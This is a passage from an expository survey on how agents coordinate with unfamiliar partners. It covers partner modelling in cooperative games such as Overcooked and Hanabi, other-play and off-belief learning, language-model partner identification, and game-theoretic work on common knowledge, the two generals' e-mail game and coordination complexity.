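
Suppose an agent and its partner have been speaking French, which is worth 5 per exchange. English would be worth 8, and an exchange in two different languages is worth nothing. With 20 exchanges left, the agent could try English once. This loses 5, but if the partner speaks English and switches, the pair gains 3 in each of the other 19 exchanges, or 57 in total. Trying English is worthwhile if the chance that the partner speaks it and will switch is above 5/57, or about 9%. With only five exchanges left, the chance would have to be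 above about 42%.

An agent can't tell from a partner's behaviour so far whether the partner can adapt. Someone who speaks only French and a bilingual person who started in French sound the same until the agent tries English. What a partner could do may therefore matter more than what it is doing. The existing theory of relevance already covers this, because a partner's policy includes how it would respond to actions the agent hasn't taken. But an agent that only watches, and always goes along with what it sees, will never learn those responses.

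### When similar partners have different returns

Rows of returns are only a rough guide to which partners call for the same response. Suppose an agent has two responses, which return 10 and 0 with one partner and 4 and 0 with another. The first response is best with both partners, so they belong to the same strategic equivalence class even though their rows, (10, 0) and (4, 0), differ.

The similarity formula can rate partners who call for opposite responses as more alike than partners who call for the same response. With values rescaled so that 10 becomes 1, partners who return (10, 0) and (4, 0) have a similarity of exp(−0.36), or about 0.70, and call for the same response. A partner who returns (0, 4) calls for the opposite response, but its similarity to the (4, 0) partner is higher, at exp(−0.32), or about 0.73.

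Dividing each row by its largest entry would make (10, 0) and (4, 0) identical. It would still separate (10, 0) from (10, 7), even though those partners have the same best response and the same best payoff, and so belong to the same valued class. An agent that might steer its partner does need to know the size of the best payoff, so that it can tell which convention is worth more. But the payoff from a bad response matters only if the agent might choose that response.

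The problem is less serious when policies either work well together or fail completely, as they mostly do in these three tasks. The researchers describe their reliance on returns as a main limitation and suggest also comparing the policies' behaviour. That could help distinguish partners, but the comparison would again include habits that don't affect the best response.

### Estimating what a partner is able to do

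*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities and keeps its estimate of them from one task to the next. A strategic equivalence class applies to one game, but a partner who can't carry plates in one task probably can't carry them in the next either.

After each task, the method draws 500 possible lists of the partner's capabilities at random. For each list, it plans how the pair would have done the task if that list were correct, and keeps the list if the plan resembles what happened. It then infers that the partner has each capability that appears in more than half of the lists it has kept.

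In a simulated flat, a robot and a person tidied up together. The person could have any combination of 20 capabilities. There are over a million such combinations, but the method came close to the correct one after five tasks. The person could overrule the robot when their plans conflicted. These corrections fell from about 75% of actions to below 30% with a fairly capable partner, and below 5% with a much less capable one. The robot doesn't need to learn all 20 capabilities, because four concern washing things outside the kitchen, which nobody can do in this flat.

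In Overcooked, the method learned to assign fewer impossible jobs, but the number of corrections hardly changed with two of the three partner types. There are many equally good ways to make a dish, and a partner's abilities don't determine which one it will choose. To predict the choice, the agent also needs to know the partner's preferences or conventions.

The same variety makes people's capabilities hard to infer. The researchers recorded 225 games by 15 people, blocking certain actions for each player. The original method got 46% to 75% of the ten capabilities wrong, largely because people rarely followed the one plan it expected. A revised version compares each game with up to 50 plans and accepts a list of capabilities if any of those plans fits. Its error was 29%, 39% and 27% for the three types of restriction.

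That is a large improvement, but the estimates are still not very useful. Two of the three types lacked three of the ten capabilities, so for those types, an agent that assumed everyone could do everything would have been wrong about 30% of the time. Tisnikar and colleagues also analysed only recorded games, so they didn't test whether the better estimates would have helped anyone cook.

### Doing without arbitrary conventions

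An agent would have less to learn about its partners if everyone avoided arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play agree on one of the nine and score 1, but usually fail with agents trained separately. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

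Other-play finds this solution by changing the training objective. Self-play maximises the return *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) of a pair of policies, while other-play maximises the average of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)), where *φ* randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game. In the lever game, *φ* shuffles the nine equal levers, so a private agreement to pull the third one gives the pair no advantage.

In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colour or rank. The colours are interchangeable, and the maximum score is 25. Agents trained with a standard self-play method scored 24 with their own partners and 2.5 with separately trained ones. Other-play, which shuffles the colours during training, raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable. Twenty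 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 when playing with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent.

Other-play requires knowing in advance which parts of a game are interchangeable, and Gessler and colleagues point out that in Overcooked this depends on the kitchen. It also does not eliminate some arbitrary conventions. For example, one Hanabi agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

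*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), the same group's next method, removes such codes without needing a list of symmetries. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if they had been random, while expecting sensible play from then on. If a partner hints that a card is green, the agent concludes only that the card is green. An agent trained with a convention of hinting only at playable cards might also infer that the card is safe to play. An off-belief agent still gives useful hints because it expects its partner to act on the information in them.

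In games where players take turns, this procedure has a unique solution for a given starting policy and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so separately trained agents should end up with the same policy. Researchers can then repeat the procedure, training agents at each new level to interpret past actions as if the previous level's policy had chosen them. This restores some inferences in a predictable order. The table shows average Hanabi scores, including scores with a partner network trained to imitate people's online games.

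| Method | With its own partner | With separately trained partners | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

The level 1 agents score almost 21 without any conventions, so most of the points in Hanabi don't depend on conventions. The drivers' game is different. Hu and colleagues use a game with the same payoffs to show that off-belief learning can settle on either solution when both players move at once. They suggest treating one player as moving first, unseen by the other. This makes the solution unique, but it doesn't help the drivers. The second driver assumes that the first has chosen at random, so neither side looks better and the second driver also chooses at random. The first driver then has no reason to prefer a side either, and the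 drivers still block each other half the time.

Removing arbitrary conventions can leave agents with nothing to coordinate on, as in the card game that Benintendi and colleagues designed. It can also fail with partners who already have a convention. An other-play agent that pulls the 0.9 lever scores nothing with someone who always pulls the third lever. *ConventionPlay* makes this objection about people, who often rely on past habits even when a more neutral solution exists. Hu and colleagues partly concede this, noting that people adapt to each other and invent conventions during a game, which off-belief learning can't do.

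An agent should probably start by avoiding conventions. If it knows nothing about its partner and gets only one try, it has little else on which to base its choice. With more time, it can learn the partner's convention, and a driver in France should certainly follow the local one.

### Language models that identify a partner but don't always adapt

Language models can also infer what kind of partner they have. In Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), *RECOLLAB*, GPT-5 uses a summary of a partner's first 20 steps in a 400-step Overcooked game to classify the partner as one of five types, such as one focused on plates or one focused on serving. The agent then uses a policy trained for that type for the rest of the game. The full system also gives GPT-5 five similar records from partners of known types. Each cell in the table gives the share of partners identified correctly and the average return.

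| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without examples | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| GPT-5 with examples | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| Correct type known from the start | 100%, 188 | 100%, 272 | 100%, 188 |

Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, earned higher returns than GPT-5 in two of the three kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, it did so while identifying fewer partners correctly. Returns varied a lot between runs, so this may be chance. It could also be real, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas confusing two partner types can ruin a game if they call for different responses and does no harm if they call for the same one.

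Wallace and colleagues also varied how long the agent watched before deciding. In Coordination Ring, they tested five lengths between 5 and 80 steps, and both accuracy and return were highest at 20. The model was often wrong when it had less time, while a longer wait meant the agent spent more steps playing a policy that didn't suit its partner, which could be hard for the pair to recover from.

A partner may also switch tasks during the game. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses Bayes' rule to track the partner's current task. For each task the partner might be doing, such as chopping or washing, the agent multiplies the task's prior probability by the probability of the partner's recent actions given that task. A language model uses the result to choose the agent's own task. If the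 agent is confident in its estimate and the partner then does something unlikely under it, the agent stops and gets a new plan from the language model.

The researchers compared the new agent with ProAgent, an earlier agent that also plans with a language model. In an open kitchen, the two were about equally good at identifying the partner's task, with 79% and 78% correct. But at 41% of its decisions, ProAgent had the right estimate and still chose or continued an unsuitable task, compared with 20% for the new agent. In a kitchen where neither cook can work alone, the rates were closer, at 47% for ProAgent and 42% for the new agent.

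They also tested the two uses of the estimate separately. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, an agent that used the estimate only to inform the language model scored 1,190, one that used it only to decide when to replan scored 1,405, and one that did both scored 1,533. An agent that simply replanned every ten steps scored almost as well, at 1,490, but it made 43 new plans per game, while the agent that did both needed two.

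The language models did not perform strongly in the cooking tasks even when they knew their partner's task at the right moment. Goel and colleagues tested their agent in nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, using GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded. In seven of the nine, at least one of two agents trained by reinforcement learning scored higher. The researchers attribute the lower scores mainly to the language model's planning, since an agent that knows what its partner is doing still has to work out a good response.

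## What partners must know about each other's knowledge

Knowing a partner's strategic equivalence class is enough if the partner has already settled on a policy. But partners often choose according to what they expect the agent to do. Suppose Alice and Bob approach each other on a road with no traffic rules, and each plans to keep to whichever side the other does. Alice's best choice depends on what Bob will do, which depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Neither can learn which side the other has chosen, because neither has chosen yet.

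Lauffer and colleagues define their classes over complete partner policies and don't ask how a partner came to adopt one. The obvious reply to the objection is that once Alice knows Bob's policy, his reasons for it don't matter. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) show that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium, even if no player knows anything about what the others know.

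In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin earn 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Both choose the second, and each knows that the other will. But Rowena doesn't know that Colin knows her choice. She thinks there is an even chance that he considers both her options equally likely and is irrationally choosing the second anyway. Her best response is still the second option, because she knows he will choose it. They earn only half of what they could, because knowing each other's choices ensures only that neither can do better alone.

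The reply is correct, but it doesn't explain how Alice could come to know Bob's policy while he is still wondering about hers. Aumann and Brandenburger don't claim to explain this. They describe their approach as an account of what players do and believe, not of why.

### Equilibrium without common knowledge

Lewis held that a convention such as keeping right must be common knowledge. Common knowledge is usually defined by an endless list, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* notes that Lewis's own account is less direct but implies this list. Many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work, also wrote that game theory depends on common knowledge.

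Aumann and Brandenburger then proved that two players can manage with much less, even if they are unsure what the other will do. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities they give to the other's actions. If both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture, the two conjectures form an equilibrium. ("Know" here means "give a probability of 1".)

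Suppose Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob will keep right. If Bob knows this, and knows that she is rational, he can be sure that she will keep right, so he will too. But Alice knows that he is sure of this and that he is rational, so she should be certain that he will keep right, which contradicts her 70% conjecture. The only pairs of conjectures that avoid such a contradiction are the three equilibria of the drivers' game: both are certain of right, both are certain of left, or each thinks the other equally likely to choose either side.

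In the third case, Alice and Bob satisfy every condition of the theorem and still block each other half the time, so knowing each other's expectations doesn't guarantee coordination. It is also a lot to know, though Aumann and Brandenburger point out that it can happen. For example, a car buyer may know the customer statistics from which the salesman forms his expectations.

With three or more players, the same conditions aren't enough. Suppose Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins if they match, and Colin wins if they don't. Matt can take a sure 2 or bet that they match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing if they don't. Everyone thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails. If their choices are independent, the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should take the 2. But if Matt thinks they have a 75% chance of matching, the bet is worth 2.25 to him. He then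 bets, even though he agrees with everyone else about each of them separately, and he wouldn't bet in any equilibrium of this game.

In this example from Aumann and Brandenburger, all three players know each other's conjectures, and the example can be extended to give them any finite number of levels of that knowledge. To guarantee an equilibrium among three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need two stronger conditions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. These conditions matter only if players are unsure of each other's choices. If all drivers know that everyone keeps right, the simpler result covers any number of them.

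### Two generals who keep sending confirmations

Common knowledge becomes important again when partners have to establish a fact by sending messages. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) retell a problem from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. Two generals on opposite hills can defeat an enemy in the valley if the enemy isn't ready and both attack at dawn. Only the first general learns whether the enemy is ready, and her messengers may not get through.

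No plan lets the generals sometimes attack together while ensuring that they never attack a ready enemy and never attack alone. The second general can't attack without a message from the first, so the first can't attack without confirmation that his message arrived. The second then needs to know that his confirmation arrived, and so on. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one can't rule out that it was lost.

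This version demands certainty, which no sensible general would. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that coordination can fail even among players who only want a high expected payoff. Morris and Shin adapt his game to the two generals. With some numbers filled in, their version has four premises:

1. There is a 10% chance that the enemy is ready, and only the first general finds out.
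2. If the enemy isn't ready, she sends a message. The generals then confirm each message they receive, until one gets lost. Each message has a 5% chance of getting lost.
3. A general who attacks gains 1 if the enemy isn't ready and the other general attacks too, and otherwise loses 4. A general who stays put gets 0.
4. Both generals are rational, and this and all the other premises are common knowledge.

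The argument starts with the case where the second general has received nothing. Either the enemy is ready (probability 0.1) or the first message got lost (probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045). The chance that the enemy is ready is therefore 0.1/0.145, or 69%, so he should stay put whatever the first general does.

If the first general has sent a message and heard nothing back, either her message got lost (probability 0.045), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.043). She thinks the first is slightly more likely. In that case the second general stays put, so she should too. The same comparison then applies to him after one message, to her after one confirmation, and so on without end.

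| Who decides | What has arrived | Reason to expect failure | Chance of this | Most to expect from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second general | Nothing | The enemy is ready | 69% | −2.45 |
| First general | No confirmation | He got no message | 51% | −1.56 |
| Second general | One message | She got no confirmation | 51% | −1.56 |
| First general | One confirmation | He got only one message | 51% | −1.56 |

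Neither general ever attacks. When the enemy isn't ready, at least ten messages in a row get through about 60% of the time. Both generals then know that the enemy isn't ready, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. They still don't attack, although either would if confident that the other would.

### Which premise to give up

The fourth premise is the least realistic, because people rarely carry such a chain of reasoning to its end. Economists widely recognise this, and the e-mail game is a standard example. If both generals follow the table only as far as the third row and attack in any situation those rows haven't ruled out, they attack together 77% of the time and the first general attacks alone 4% of the time. They do better than perfect reasoners because they stop early. People also often coordinate without any messages, as they did when Schelling asked where and when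 they would meet in New York.

For partners who share one payoff, the third premise matters more. A general who stays put loses nothing when the other attacks alone, so the two have different interests. Morris and Shin remove this conflict by making both lose when only one attacks. Suppose the second general attacks whenever he has received a message. If the first general has heard nothing back, her expected payoff is now −1.56 from attacking and −1.95 from staying put, because she shares the loss if he attacks alone. She should therefore attack, and when the enemy isn't ready, the generals can attack together 95% of the time with the same unreliable messages.

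This works because in any common-payoff game, the best joint plan is an equilibrium. If one agent could gain by departing from it, the whole team would gain, and the plan wouldn't have been the best. But never attacking is also an equilibrium, and its expected payoff is 0 instead of 0.675. The generals, like the drivers, still have to know which of the two equilibria they are playing.

The second premise is easy to drop, even if the generals' interests differ. Suppose the first general sends one message and the second attacks if he gets it, without confirming. She is 95% sure that it arrived, and attacking is worthwhile if she is more than 80% sure that he will attack too. She therefore attacks, and so does he if the message arrives. The generals did worse with confirmations because each confirmation became a new last message that might have been lost.

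A mediator can help too. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) finds that players can coordinate if a mediator informs both of them, so that neither relies on the other for the news, and the messages are reliable enough. With the numbers above, and a separate message to each general, either general who gets the news can be 95% sure that the other has it.

### How close to common knowledge is close enough

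Neither a single message nor a long series of confirmations creates common knowledge, but only the single message comes close in a useful sense. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a measure of this closeness called common *p*-belief, where *p* is a probability. A fact is common 0.9-belief, for example, if each person is at least 90% sure of it, each is at least 90% sure that all of them are that sure, and so on without end.

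Common *p*-belief can be established without checking infinitely many levels. It is enough to find an event such that, whenever it happens, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* to its having happened and to the fact being true. When the generals rely on a single message, that event is "the message was sent and arrived". If it happens, the second general is certain of it and the first is 95% sure, so it is common 0.95-belief that the enemy isn't ready. This is above the 80% they need. If confirmations continue endlessly, there is always a general who thinks that the last message probably got lost, so no such event exists for any *p* of one half or more.

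Extra information can even do harm. If the generals knew only that there was a 90% chance the enemy wasn't ready, they would have common 0.9-belief that it wasn't. Both could then attack every time and earn 0.5 on average, while generals who exchange confirmations earn 0.

The exact wording of the definition also matters. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, considers a similar chain in which one person thinks it likely that the other thinks it likely that the first thinks it likely, and so on. In some situations, every link in this chain holds with at least 99% confidence almost all the time, yet the fact is never common belief even at the 51% level. Common *p*-belief is stronger because, at each level, each person must think it likely that *both* people meet the previous level's condition.

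Common *p*-belief can replace common knowledge of the payoffs if *p* is close enough to 1, the game is finite, and each player's equilibrium action is strictly better than the alternatives. Morris and Shin trace this result to Monderer and Samet.

It can fail if players choose from a continuous range of actions. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the generals meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end (0) and a restaurant at the other (1). They want to be close together, and each wants the other to be near the bar in dry weather and near the restaurant in wet weather. One general sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong, say, 10% of the time.

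If the visitor goes to 0 or 1 according to the forecast, the local general should hedge and go to 0.1 or 0.9. The visitor should then go to 0.18 or 0.82. Each response shrinks the gap between the dry-forecast and wet-forecast positions by a fifth, so the only stable outcome is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather. Better forecasts slow the shrinking but don't stop it. Conflicting interests also matter, because neither general considers how their own position benefits the other. If both received the sum of the two payoffs, going to the bar when it seems dry and the restaurant when it seems wet would be an equilibrium again, even with these forecasts.

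### Messages that always arrive, but nobody knows when

Common knowledge can fail to arise even if no message gets lost. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) describes a message from Alice to Bob that takes either one or two seconds to arrive. After two seconds, Alice knows that Bob has it. But Bob may have just received it, and for all he knows, she sent it one second ago and isn't yet sure that it has arrived. Another second removes that doubt but leaves a similar one about what Alice knows of Bob's knowledge, and so on. By this standard, two people who shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it, because each perceives the handshake after a slightly uncertain delay.

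Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition of common knowledge so that it no longer requires everyone to know at the same instant. When Alice sends the message, she must know that when Bob receives it, he will know that she knew its content when she sent it, and so on. A carrier pigeon that takes seven or eight hours creates common knowledge in this sense if it always arrives.

They apply this to two generals who plan to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. If the first sends an emissary at about noon and the trip takes one or two hours, the first can start preparing once the emissary leaves, and the second once the emissary arrives. The new definition doesn't help the generals in the e-mail game, whose messages may never arrive.

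Even when partners all want the same thing, having to keep track of what they know about each other can also make planning too hard for any general algorithm. Berwanger and Mathew (2014), in *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps*, study games that never end, in which players with a common goal see only parts of the situation. No algorithm can determine for every such game whether the players have a joint strategy that is sure to win. In the hard cases, the players must reason about each other's knowledge to ever greater depth. If the players keep regaining common knowledge of the current state, however the game goes, an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take a very long time.

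### Who has to hear from whom

In a group, not everyone has to know the same things. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) models people who use a network to tell each other how willing they are to take part in something. Chwe finds that minimal sufficient networks, which get everyone to take part and have no unnecessary links, arrange people in stages, from initial to late adopters. Each stage has to know about the earlier ones, and the people within a stage need common knowledge among themselves.

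Suppose five neighbours are each deciding whether to help clear a fallen tree from the road. Ann and Ben will each help if at least two people do, counting themselves. Cara will help if at least three do, and Dev and Eve only if all five do. Everyone knows who talks to whom, but they know how willing another person is only if that person tells them.

- **Ann and Ben** have to hear from each other. If only Ann heard from Ben, she would know that he was willing but also that he couldn't count on her.
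- **Cara** has to hear from Ann and Ben, who don't need to hear from her.
- **Dev and Eve** have to hear from the other three and from each other.

That makes 12 one-way links, compared with 20 if everyone told everyone else. Ann can start work without knowing that Cara, Dev and Eve exist.

### The shortest announcement that works

Agents may not need to hear from each other if a coordinator knows the whole situation. *Coordination Complexity* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2015) studies how much that coordinator has to announce. Each agent knows only its own part of the problem, hears the same announcement as everyone else and then acts. The coordination complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits the coordinator must announce, in the worst case, for the agents to reach a solution of the required quality.

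The main example from Cummings and colleagues has *n* people and *k* types of goods, each in limited supply. Each person knows which types they can use, and the aim is to give as many people as possible something useful. Announcing who gets what takes about *n* log *k* bits. Cummings and colleagues prove that an announcement of order *k* log *n* bits is enough for a nearly optimal result. With a million people and 100 types, the full list takes about 6.6 million bits, while *k* log₂ *n* is only about 2,000, though the bound leaves out a constant factor.

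The coordinator announces something like a price for each type, and people choose the option that is best for them. Prices alone can leave too many ties between options. Suppose 1,000 drivers can use either of two car parks with 500 spaces each. If both have the same price, every driver is indifferent, and all might choose the same one.

Cummings and colleagues therefore compute the prices for a slightly altered problem that subtracts a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of each person's shares. The penalty is lowest when the shares are equal, so each driver's only best choice is now half of each car park. A driver can do this by tossing a coin. On average, only about 13 of the 1,000 drivers then find their car park full. The coordinator must also round the prices to keep the announcement short. The rest of the proof shows that neither the penalty nor the rounding makes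 the solution much worse.

They also prove that the announcement can't be much shorter, because for any fixed standard of approximation, the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to *k*. The proof starts with goods that only one person can have. Suppose each of 1,000 people can use three goods, two from a crowded group of 125 goods and one from the remaining 875. If everyone takes the good from the larger group, at least 875 people get something. But the three goods look alike to the person choosing, and a random guess is right only a third of the time. An announcement that let most people identify the right good would have to carry information about a long series of independent random choices, so it can't be short. To extend the result to goods that many people can share, the researchers make many copies of each person.

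In this model, people don't need to know anything about each other, but they have to agree beforehand on how to respond to every possible announcement. The count of bits doesn't include this agreement. Drivers who could make such an agreement wouldn't need an announcement, because they could agree to keep right. Alice and Bob have no agreement, so even if both heard the same announcement, each would still have to guess how the other would respond to it.
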